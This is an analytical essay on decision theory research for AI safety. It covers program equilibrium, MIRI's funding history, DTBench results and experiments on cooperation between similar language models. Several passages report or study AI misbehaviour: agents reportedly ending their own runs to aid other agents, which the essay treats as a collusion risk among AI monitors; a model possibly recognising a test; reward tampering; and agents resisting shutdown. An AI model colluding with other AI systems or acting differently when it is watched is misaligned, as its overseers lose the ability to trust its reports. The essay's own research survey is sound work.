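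They also study programs that have access to only part of each other's code. They prove that if you can always swap your program for one that looks the same to your opponent but acts differently, reading code achieves nothing, and the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. Testing a program on sample cases has this weakness if the program can distinguish a test from the actual game. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation.

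They regard that as a possible danger, because AI systems that are supposed to police one another might collude instead. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident ended their own runs to get information for others. The incident doesn't show that the agents were reasoning like FairBot, but it makes it more important to know what such agents can learn about each other. Designers may now want to prevent the kind of cooperation that the 2014 work aimed to produce.

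*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in games where players submit programs, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. Interpreting code this way is more practical than searching for proofs, but it loses FairBot's guarantee, because a model that misreads its opponent's code may cooperate with a program that defects.

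### Economists and logicians as the competition

Most of this looks new if it is compared only with philosophy. Philosophers discussed probabilities for one's own acts at length, but the work on programs that read each other's code came mainly from economists and computer scientists, and Löb's theorem came from logic. A safety donor who asked a philosophy department whether CliqueBot was a new idea might have been told that it was, even though McAfee had described it thirty years earlier.

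One puzzle that MIRI presents as a problem for AI agents closely resembles a problem in economics. In a game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, she loses only 25 cents. Under updateless decision theory, she keeps even a low card hidden. Economists have studied the same problem since about 1980, in models of sellers who choose whether to reveal the quality of their goods.

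FairBot is still an advance by people motivated by AI safety. Löb's theorem had been available since 1955 and CliqueBot since 1984. Others had noticed how fragile CliqueBot was, but nobody had combined it with Löb's theorem. The computer scientists Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge tried to find stable pairs of strategies that depend on each other's output, but many games had several such pairs or none. Much of the other work after Tennenholtz was about which outcomes programs could sustain in equilibrium. Similarly, economists had posed the problem that MIRI's researchers helped to solve with reflective oracles.

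"Academic philosophy" is therefore too narrow a comparison for this part of the research, and department boundaries are not very informative. Gaifman, for example, worked in a philosophy department and published his paper in a logic journal. For the five-and-ten problem, philosophers and logicians are the right people to compare with. They had worked out most of what goes wrong but had no fix that a programmer could use. For programs that read each other's code, economists and computer scientists are the most likely to do the work otherwise. A donor who wants to know whether such work would happen without AI-safety funding should ask them, because program equilibrium was already an established topic in their fields before MIRI's researchers took it up.

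## Who works on decision theory for AI today, and how neglected is it?

In 2017, researchers at Cambridge and Munich started a conference series called Decision Theory and the Future of AI. One organiser was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival, so part of the motive was the same as MIRI's. Cambridge hosted the first meeting, LMU Munich the second in 2018, and the Australian National University the third in 2019. Covid prevented a fourth in Beijing.

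The topics went well beyond Newcomb's problem. CSER's announcement of the Munich meeting, *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes links with quantum information theory, social network analysis and causal inference. The meeting's invited speakers included Spohn, the causal decision theorist who came to favour taking one box.

The series led to a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Its editors, Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021), in *Decision Theory and the Future of AI*, introduce seven papers:

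| Authors | Subject |
|---|---|
| Oesterheld | Which decision theory describes an agent that seeks an overseer's approval |
| Easwaran | A classification of Newcomb problems and decision theories |
| Stern | Whether causes must come before their effects, and what follows for causal decision theory (CDT) |
| Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu | Causal networks as descriptions of an agent's beliefs |
| Zaffalon and Miranda | Rational choice with incomplete preferences |
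| Kipper | Whether intelligence requires data compression |
| Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna | When a learning agent has a reason to tamper with its own reward |

Only the first two are mainly about Newcomb-like problems, so counting all seven as competition for MIRI's work would be a mistake, even though the issue was about decision theory and AI. Easwaran's paper is the closest to the earlier dispute about acts and dispositions. It sorts decision theories by the point at which the imagined intervention occurs. Some of these theories recognise several such points, and therefore several conflicting notions of rationality.

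LMU Munich's *Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes a joint project with Cambridge that grew out of the same collaboration and ran from 2020 to 2024.

Some academic philosophers work directly on safety problems. Elliott Thornley, for example, does the kind of work a safety funder wants. He applies decision theory to building an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. He proposes training agents that have no preference between an earlier shutdown and a later one, but still prefer more money to less for any given shutdown time. Such a gap in preferences differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would block the off switch if someone offered it an extra dollar to keep running, and an agent with the gap wouldn't. Thornley deliberately drops the standard representation theorems' assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options.

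### Groups active in 2026

At Carnegie Mellon University's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and his colleagues study how AI agents could cooperate. In August 2026, members of the lab and of a research fellowship on cooperative AI published a large experiment in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026).

Oesterheld, who has written with Conitzer, was by then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI-safety group. He and three colleagues there worked with the AI company Anthropic on tests of how well language models reason about questions that experiments can't easily settle. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes three such tests, one of which is entirely about decision theory.

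Work on the classic theories also continues. Neal and Sjölander both wrote about Newcomb's problem in 2026, and Neal cites Yudkowsky and Soares's paper alongside Nozick, Lewis and Joyce. The two literatures are therefore less separate than they were in 2010, when Meacham's article appeared.

### How language models answer

Oesterheld and his co-authors released the decision theory test, now called DTBench, in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions. 407 of them test understanding, such as what CDT recommends in some case, and have a correct answer. Random guessing would score 40% on these. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no agreed answer.

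The 2024 study found that models that understood decision theory better were more likely to agree with evidential decision theory (EDT). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern. Models also understood decision theory better and agreed with EDT more when they spent more computation on each question.

Models may choose EDT's answers because they don't understand CDT. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, found some support for this, with scores of 93.8% on questions about EDT and only 48.7% on questions about CDT. But this can't explain the choices of the best current models. According to Cooper and colleagues, Fable 5 answers 98% of DTBench's understanding questions correctly. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test on a forum, also found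 that the major models take one box. If so, they disagree with most decision theorists.

It is less clear that the models favour EDT in particular. Most of DTBench's attitude questions don't distinguish EDT from functional decision theory (FDT), and the scoring counts only agreement with EDT and CDT. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or one of its relatives would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times. FDT therefore matches 100 of the 102 choices, while EDT matches at most 92 and CDT at most 10.

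Anthropic quotes from one of the transcripts in which the theories disagreed. In the case, roughly, a perfect predictor knows whether a scandal is going to ruin you. She sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if there is no scandal and you will pay, or there is a scandal and you won't. EDT recommends paying, because paying would show that there is no scandal. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. If scandals happen 10% of the time, someone who would pay gets the letter in the other 90% of cases and loses $900 on average, while suffering just as many scandals as someone who would refuse. FDT and CDT both recommend refusing, and so did Mythos 5.

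Twelve transcripts is a small sample, and no expert checked whether the model was right about what FDT recommends. Anthropic also thinks the model may have answered as it did partly because it recognised a test. Cooper gives another reason for caution. He reviewed 17 questions on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't fully agree with EDT, and he thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them, so FDT doesn't explain those choices either. In one of these 13, a disguised version of the medical case, Opus gave up the harmless pleasure, although FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend indulging. Another 16 partial disagreements came from questions that Cooper considers confounded, such as those about whether an argument for one theory is good.

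### Cooperation between similar models

Kundu and colleagues tested language models' choices in games instead of their opinions about theories. They told each of nine models that it was playing a prisoner's dilemma against another agent and gave it a similarity score between 0% and 100%. They asked for each decision ten times.

Every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time when similarity wasn't mentioned. Six of the nine cooperated more as the similarity score rose, defecting at 0% and cooperating fully from somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected whatever the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its decisions at a score of 80%, but defected again at higher scores. Each setting had only ten answers, so we can't conclude much from small differences between models.

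The models mostly explained their choices by their own interests and hardly ever by the total welfare of both players. As the score rose, they more often reasoned that similar agents would make the same choice, and did so in up to 96% of explanations. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as a causal decision theorist would.

Kundu and colleagues propose a way to calculate when such cooperation is stable. Let b be the probability that the other agent changes its choice in the same way if you change yours; otherwise, it keeps its original choice. Suppose two prisoners face the same sentences as before (one year each for silence, five each for confessing, and none or ten if only one confesses). If both are staying silent, switching to confession leads to 5b years on average, so silence is stable if 5b is at least 1, meaning b is at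 least 20%. If both are confessing, switching to silence leads to b + 10(1 − b) years on average, so confession is stable if this is at least 5, meaning b is at most 5/9, or about 56%. Between 20% and 56%, either pattern can persist, depending on where the agents start, so a designer who knows b still has to choose the starting point.

This bears on how far one program's output depends on a similar program's, a problem that FDT's supporters had left open. Kundu and colleagues measured similarity by comparing models' answers on existing tests of moral dilemmas, scientific knowledge and other subjects. But the choice of test made little or no difference to how much the models cooperated, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. When models judged similarity themselves by reading each other's reasoning, they consistently rated themselves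 as very similar and cooperated more reliably. Neither method shows that one model's choice depends on the other's in the sense FDT needs.

### What learning agents settle on

A designer may never choose a decision theory explicitly, because training will produce one. For example, if a program plays Newcomb's problem many times and gradually shifts towards the act with the higher average payoff so far, what it learns depends on what the predictor can foresee.

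If she foresees each individual choice with 99% accuracy, taking one box pays far more on average, so the program learns to do that. An early study, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), found that simple learning agents came to choose the option with the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose she knows only how often the program takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. If the program takes one box 60% of the time, taking one box earns $600,000 on average and taking both earns $601,000, so the program shifts towards taking both. When it takes one box only 10% of the time, the averages are $100,000 and $101,000, so it keeps shifting. It ends up always taking both boxes and getting $1,000, even though it followed its averages correctly at every step.

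The second result is an instance of a theorem that Bell and colleagues published in 2021. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), they showed that agents that learn the values of acts in this way can settle only on ratifiable policies, and so may miss the best one. (An act is ratifiable, in Jeffrey's sense, if it still looks best once you have decided on it.) The 2026 paper tests a different kind of learner on Newcomb-like problems. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the underlying theory, motivated by AI safety.

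Training against copies creates a similar pressure. Suppose a model plays FairBot's game, with the same prizes, against copies of itself and cooperates 80% of the time. Cooperating earns it 0.8 × $2 = $1.60 on average, and defecting earns it 0.8 × $3 + 0.2 × $1 = $2.60. Training that rewards the better-paid choice will increase defection until the copies earn only $1 each. Anthropic cites this kind of argument from Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who argues that reinforcement learning may push models towards CDT. Anthropic's models have so far moved away from CDT as they improved, so any such pressure has been weak or something else has outweighed it.

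Oesterheld's paper in the *Synthese* issue shows that an agent's choices also depend on how its overseer assigns rewards. Suppose an overseer scores an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem without looking in the opaque box. If she uses EDT's calculation, she gives taking one box the higher score. Even a causal agent will then take one box, because its choice causes the score. If she instead opens the boxes and scores the agent by the money it receives, a causal agent takes both. Anyone who trains an AI with human approval therefore has to consider the overseer's decision theory as well as the agent's.

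### Counting the researchers

In 2020 Andrew Critch, who proved the result about FairBots with limited time, rated several areas of AI research. He gave agent foundations, the mathematical work on idealised agents that includes decision theory, a neglect score of 9 out of 10 for 2015 and 8 for 2020, and forecast 7 for 2030. He thought preference learning (teaching machines what people want) had gone from 5 to 1 over the same years and would reach 0 by 2030. He estimated that about half of the progress in agent foundations came from MIRI, and named Conitzer's group, then at Duke, and Joe Halpern's at Cornell as the other main sources of valuable work.

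Critch called his scores entirely subjective. He gave agent foundations only 3 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing human extinction, because better theories of agency could also help people build dangerous systems. A funder who relied on the neglect score alone would miss this low rating. His figure for MIRI is also out of date, since MIRI now works mainly on policy and public communication.

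Nobody publishes a count of the people who work on decision theory for AI, so these figures are rough. About 48 specialists in decision theory answered the question on Newcomb's problem in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Roughly 23% of the philosophers invited took the survey, so if specialists were as likely to respond as anyone else, there were about 210 of them (48 / 0.23). Many work on other parts of decision theory, such as attitudes to risk. Safety researchers are harder to count. The August 2026 papers from Redwood and Carnegie Mellon have nine authors between them, not counting the two from Anthropic, and some of the nine spend much of their time on other work.

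| | Low | High | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic specialists in decision theory | 150 | 300 | The survey figure of 210, with a margin either way |
| Those active on CDT, EDT and their rivals | 40 | 150 | Between a quarter and a half of the specialists |
| Their papers a year on these theories | 20 | 150 | Between half a paper and one paper each |
| Full-time safety researchers | 6 | 27 | Nine authors at a third to all of their time, then doubled or tripled for people elsewhere |

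Most of the fractions in the last column are guesses. The estimate leaves out economists and computer scientists who study games between programs, and someone like Thornley could count as either an academic or a safety researcher. Still, it seems likely that academics outnumber full-time safety researchers, perhaps several times over, and that both groups are small.

The number of people working on decision theory may also soon be a poor measure of effort. Cooper and colleagues think that once AI systems can do this kind of research as well as human experts, they might produce far more of it than people do unaided. Answering a multiple-choice question about CDT is much easier than inventing a better theory, so success on DTBench isn't evidence that models can already do such research. Another of their tests compares models' ratings of arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI risk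 with experts' ratings. The best models were still well below the ceiling in August 2026, but Cooper and colleagues tentatively expect scores to start levelling off near it in about a year.

### How much should the academics count?

Whether the field is neglected depends less on these totals than on the relevance weight, r, which is the share of one academic's work that a safety researcher would otherwise have to do. It ranges from 0, where the academics' work is no substitute for safety research, to 1, where each academic is as good as another safety researcher.

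Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10 safety researchers and 100 academics. The useful workforce is then 10 + 100r people. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of the workforce adds the same amount of value. The value of one more safety researcher is then roughly proportional to

1 / (10 + 100r).

| Relevance weight r | Useful workforce | Value of one more researcher |
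|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1/10 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1/20 |
| 1 | 110 | 1/110 |

A funder who thinks the academics' work is irrelevant should therefore value an extra researcher eleven times as highly as a funder who thinks it is all relevant should. Uncertainty about the headcounts matters less, changing the value by a factor of about four. With r fixed at 0.1, the low estimates above (6 safety researchers and 40 academics) give 1/10 and the high ones (27 and 150) give 1/42.

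An average value of r can also hide how unevenly the relevant work is distributed. Suppose 10 of the 100 academics do work like Thornley's, with a weight of 1, while the other 90 argue about classic cases, with a weight of 0.02. Together they contribute 10 + 1.8 = 11.8 researchers' worth of relevant work, so the average weight is about 0.12. But the first ten do about 85% of that work, and a funder could learn more by reading their papers than by refining the total.

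The weight also varies with the question. It is close to 1 for the definitions of CDT and EDT, and a new researcher would add almost nothing by deriving them again. It is probably close to 0 for the question of how strongly one program's output depends on a similar program's. A grant for work on that question could be good even if decision theory as a whole is fairly crowded.

The calculation assumes that older work replaces new work. This is debatable, because earlier philosophy may make a new researcher more productive. Logical induction, for example, built on an idea from Hacking and Eells.

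Whether this reverses the result depends on how the older work helps. Suppose r is 0.1 and the literature lets every safety researcher work three times as fast. The ten existing researchers then do the work of 30, and one more is worth 3/(30 + 10) = 3/40. That is more than 1/20 but less than the 1/10 she would be worth if philosophers had never worked on the subject. Under logarithmic returns, no increase in speed can raise her value above 1/10, because her colleagues also get through the easy problems faster.

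The older work could instead make each new result more valuable. If it tripled the value of everything safety researchers found, one more researcher would be worth 3/20, more than 1/10. DTBench may be an example. A record of which boxes a language model takes would mean little to a developer who didn't know what each decision theory recommends and how its followers treat copies of themselves. Philosophers' work on those questions helps the developer use the record to judge whether one copy of a model can be trusted to report another.

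## What has AI safety money bought, and would it have happened anyway?

In 2016 MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year and spent most of its research time on agent foundations, its mathematical work on idealised agents. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, was deciding how much to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff had found the research hard to judge, so they organised a fairly extensive review.

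Open Philanthropy wanted to know what one more hire would contribute, so it asked MIRI for work by newer staff. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous eighteen months. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed them. The advisers included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

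Four of the five pieces were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a theorem-proving program can reason about programs like itself. None was about Newcomb's problem, so the review is poor evidence about functional decision theory (FDT) and similar theories.

The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the theorem-proving paper, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. After talking to the advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial for making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years.

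Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. One reason for the grant was that MIRI's research would probably attract less money from traditional sources than most other work Open Philanthropy could support. If so, the redundancy argument is wrong about who pays for this kind of research, even though academics had been studying closely related problems for decades. But traditional funders may also turn down research because it isn't very good, and Open Philanthropy hadn't ruled that out in MIRI's case. Several of its other reasons, such as MIRI's early role in explaining the problem of aligning AI with human values, had little to do with the papers.

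### MIRI's reply and a lost bet

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticisms as reasonable. Its main defence was that the reviewers had seen two steps towards a better result. According to *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016), one step was a method of assigning probabilities that respects logical relations between mathematical claims. For example, if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities never add up to more than one. The other step, from a different paper, was a method that learns from patterns and so comes to treat a remote digit of pi as equally likely to be a 5 or a 3.

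The simplest versions of these methods turned out to be incompatible. Garrabrant and his colleagues tried to get the advantages of both, which led them to logical induction, in which traders bet on mathematical statements. Logical induction was one of the five results in the review, but nobody had written it up and MIRI wanted to keep it confidential, so no outside reviewer assessed it.

Soares also thought a nonprofit should do this research because the kind of problem MIRI looked for was often "an awkward fit for academia". These problems might not be especially hard, but they didn't suit the usual methods of computer science. One of the outside reviewers was enthusiastic about the general area but not about the particular problems MIRI chose, and thought its staff had no real feel for computer science.

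Gregory Lewis, who had complained about MIRI's lack of tangible results more than four years earlier, was not reassured. He could accept an unusual choice of problems, since nobody knew which approach to AI safety would work, but the quality of the output worried him. He thought that if Dewey was still unconvinced after 100 hours, the best explanation was that MIRI wasn't doing much good research. He also complained that MIRI had hyped its decision theory, which had then remained obscure. He bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would be no more favourable. Lewis lost, and at Shulman's request the money went to MIRI.

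### Later grants and the end of the programme

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. It did so mainly because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy wouldn't normally have made such a grant because of one review. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

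Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years. A committee chose the amount by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy gave much the same pros and cons as before. In 2020 it gave another $7,703,750. The four grants total $14.6 million.

MIRI could use the money for anything, so the whole sum can't be counted as spending on decision theory. In 2017 MIRI started another line of research, which Soares said in December 2020 had largely failed. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), the organisation spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, compared with $1.65 million in 2015.

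In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave to work independently. AI was advancing so fast that Yudkowsky and Soares had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. The advisers had given a similar reason in 2016, that the research would probably come too late to affect AI built by deep learning. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both. They don't seem to have closed it for lack of money, since MIRI hadn't needed to raise any for several years, and they didn't say that academics had made it unnecessary. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asks for money for two teams working towards international coordination to stop the race to superintelligence.

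### Who pays now

Abram Demski, who defended updateless decision theory (UDT) against MacAskill, lost his job when the team closed. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he reports spending much of his research time in the first half of 2024 discussing the team's future, and later looking for grants and jobs.

His application for 2025, Manifund's *Understanding Trust* (2025), asks for $144,000, made up of a $124,800 salary and $19,200 for health insurance. He could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere and charges donors 60% of that. The main subject is "tiling", which means finding conditions under which an agent that can rewrite itself will keep certain properties, such as the ones that make it safe. By the time he posted the application, his funding looked like this:

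| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| One private donor | $100,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $10,000, before it rejected his main application |
| Long-Term Future Fund | No decision yet |
| Small donors on Patreon | About $2,000 a month |

It took about six months and some legal advice to work out how the private donor could pay Demski. He says he knows of nobody else, apart from his students, who is still working on tiling. An applicant has an incentive to say this, but it is plausible because MIRI had employed most of the likely candidates.

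The cost of the 2026 work at Redwood Research and Carnegie Mellon is harder to separate, because some of the researchers also work on other subjects. For the whole field, the 6 to 27 full-time safety researchers estimated earlier would cost roughly $0.9 million to $3.9 million a year at $144,000 each. Organisations have other expenses, and the larger grant that Open Philanthropy considered in 2016 worked out at $250,000 to $375,000 per new researcher, which would put the total between $1.5 million and $10 million. The field now depends on much less money than MIRI alone was spending in 2020, unless the true headcount is near the top of the range.

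### Would the results have appeared anyway?

A grant's counterfactual value is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. For MIRI's best-known results, that depends on whether anyone else was close to finding them and on what the people who found them would have done without the money. It also depends on whether academics used the results, since a new theorem that nobody uses may be worth very little.

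Most of the ideas came before the large grants. Yudkowsky, Dai and Nesov had proposed the main ideas behind FDT by 2010, and the paper on FairBot appeared in 2014. Garrabrant and his colleagues developed logical induction before Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. Other donors therefore paid for most of this work, and some of it may have needed no grant.

FDT has the weakest case for having depended on safety money. Soares thinks MIRI's approach helped find a simple rule that does better than causal decision theory (CDT) in Newcomb's problem and better than evidential decision theory in medical cases. But Gauthier's 1986 rule also does both, because an agent's disposition can influence a predictor but not an inherited condition. Only FDT's treatment of the agent as a computation has no close forerunner in philosophy. Dai and Nesov developed their contributions in forum discussions, so something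 like UDT could have appeared without a research budget, although Dai also needed Yudkowsky's hints. Donors paid for MIRI's staff to later explain the theory to academics, most of whom rejected it.

Logical induction is the strongest candidate for a result that would not have happened without AI safety money. Neither Hacking nor Gaifman had an algorithm with comparable guarantees, and some computer scientists have since built on the result. A university also seems like a bad place to have found it, because a researcher who needed to impress reviewers like Open Philanthropy's would have had little reason to write the two preliminary papers. But researchers who don't need to impress reviewers can also continue work that never produces anything useful, which is why Lewis wanted good papers and recognition from other researchers before he would trust MIRI's judgement.

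It is harder to say what the researchers who developed logical induction would have done without MIRI. Open Philanthropy guessed that funding MIRI mostly added people to AI safety rather than drawing them away from places where they would do more good, such as the leading AI companies. If that is right, the donors' money probably didn't displace much other safety research.

FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, falls somewhere between FDT and logical induction. Economists and computer scientists already had everything they needed to find it, but thirty years passed between McAfee's paper and the 2014 paper on FairBot. Academics have used this work more than FDT, and researchers were still extending it in 2026. Slepnev had proved the central result before the 2014 paper, so the grants may have mattered more for the theory that others built around it.

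The ranges in the last column are guesses:

| Result | Closest outside work | Chance that others would have published it by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDT: judging dispositions or policies | Gauthier, Fisher, Meacham | 100%, since they did |
| FDT: treating the agent as a computation | Spohn | 20–50% |
| Logical induction | Hacking, Gaifman | 10–30% |
| FairBot | McAfee, Tennenholtz | 30–60% |

The price of a result depends heavily on the chance that someone else would have found it anyway. MIRI's spending for 2015 and its projected spending for 2016 total about $3.5 million. Suppose logical induction was the only valuable result from those two years, and there was a 20% chance that someone else would have found it by now. Donors then paid about $4.4 million ($3.5 million / 0.8) per result that the world would otherwise lack. If the chance was 90%, they paid $35 million. These figures don't measure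 whether logical induction has made any AI system safer, and Open Philanthropy's advisers had good reasons to doubt that it would.

### If nobody ever solves decision theory

Wei Dai thinks decision theory research is useful, even though he doesn't expect people to solve decision theory so thoroughly that an AI wouldn't need to find and fix flaws in its own. He thinks the research may show what rationality is, show whether philosophy can make real progress, and help with puzzles such as free will. He also hopes it will put human reasoning on firmer foundations and help people foresee how an AI with a flawed decision procedure could fail.

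Yudkowsky gave an example of such a failure in 2018. One AI proposes how to divide $10 with another, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. If a causal agent expects the other to refuse any offer below $9.99, it will offer $9.99 and keep one cent. The other agent can adopt this policy because it has already worked out that the causal agent will give in. Yudkowsky thought a causal agent would also fail to build a successor that avoids the problem, because it believes its choice of successor can't influence the other agent's policy.

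Michael Cohen doubted that the details of a successor are so predictable, and pointed out that a sufficiently powerful AI could stop anyone from building such an opponent. He was over 99% confident that a superintelligence with the right goals would be good enough even if it started with CDT, and wanted decision theory researchers to move to other safety problems. Yudkowsky agreed that CDT might do for an AI with a limited task, but thought its designers should still understand the alternative. He gave the example of a programmer who chooses a simple sorting method because it is easier to debug, and said he would trust her much more if she also understood the complicated one.

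A reader of Dai's post objected that most of his reasons apply to many kinds of research. The reader said that other problems in AI safety are also philosophical and intellectually important, and that solving them would have more direct uses. Dai replied that he hadn't meant to argue for decision theory over other subjects, but that he did find it more tractable than, for example, working out whether a physical system is having a good or bad experience. He thought that a decision theory has to handle so many problems at once that people can recognise clear progress. He admitted that the recent lack of such progress was evidence against this.

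The reader's objection seems right as advice to funders. If decision theory and another safety problem would both teach us about rationality and philosophy, those benefits are no reason to choose decision theory. Foreseeing failures is a benefit more specific to decision theory, but it may mostly require applying existing theories to AI rather than inventing a better one.

A funder should also be careful when comparing decision theory with newer research, whose flaws may be less well known. Dewey thought it about 75% likely that other work, especially on machines that learn to reason from people, was more promising than MIRI's. Dai worried that Christiano's version of that approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it, since he thought MIRI's work had been discussed online at least ten times as much.

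### What should the next grant pay for?

Paying an independent researcher probably has the clearest effect on whether the work happens. If Demski took a job at $100 an hour, most work on tiling could stop. But he expects progress to be slow, and says that research this abstract often takes decades to become useful. He also put only a 75% probability on spending at least 60% of his time on the problem. Independent researchers also usually lack supervision, and Open Philanthropy's advisers thought supervision would make a graduate student substantially more productive.

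A philosopher already has a salary, so a grant pays her to change subject. It adds little if she was going to write about AI anyway, or if she uses the time to write another paper on the classic cases. The funder could avoid this by paying for work on a specific question, such as how strongly one program's output depends on that of a similar program written by someone else. A philosopher who rejects FDT could still do this work well, and might notice mistakes that FDT's supporters miss.

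Computer science groups can supervise students and run experiments on current AI models, which makes their work more likely to be useful soon. Research on games between programs is an established topic in their field, so they can also ask other funders to pay for it. A safety funder should therefore ask, before making a grant, which experiments the group would drop without the money. Tests of whether copies of a model will protect one another seem a good choice, because they bear directly on proposals to have AI systems police each other.

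The remaining option is to pay people to write up ideas they already have. Demski says there are many unpublished results on tiling, including his work with Martín Soto on combining UDT with logical uncertainty. A good write-up would let others check these results and build on them. It can also help funders. Open Philanthropy couldn't get an outside review of logical induction in 2016 because there was no paper, and a very positive review the following year led to a grant more than seven times as large. Working with an academic may also help, as it did when Soares and Levinstein published FDT in a leading philosophy journal.

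Suppose Demski takes three months to write up a result, and this costs $36,000. For $144,000, a funder could pay for either four write-ups or a year of new research. If half of the results are good and each has a 20% chance of being published by someone else anyway, the write-ups add 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6 good results. These numbers are invented, but a year of new research on problems this hard would rarely produce as much.

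Writing up finished work therefore looks like the best use of a small grant, provided that someone outside the group first checks that the results are worth publishing. One or two such grants might cover all the finished work there is, though. After that, experiments by computer scientists look better if the funder expects powerful AI within a few years, and independent research looks better if the funder expects it later.
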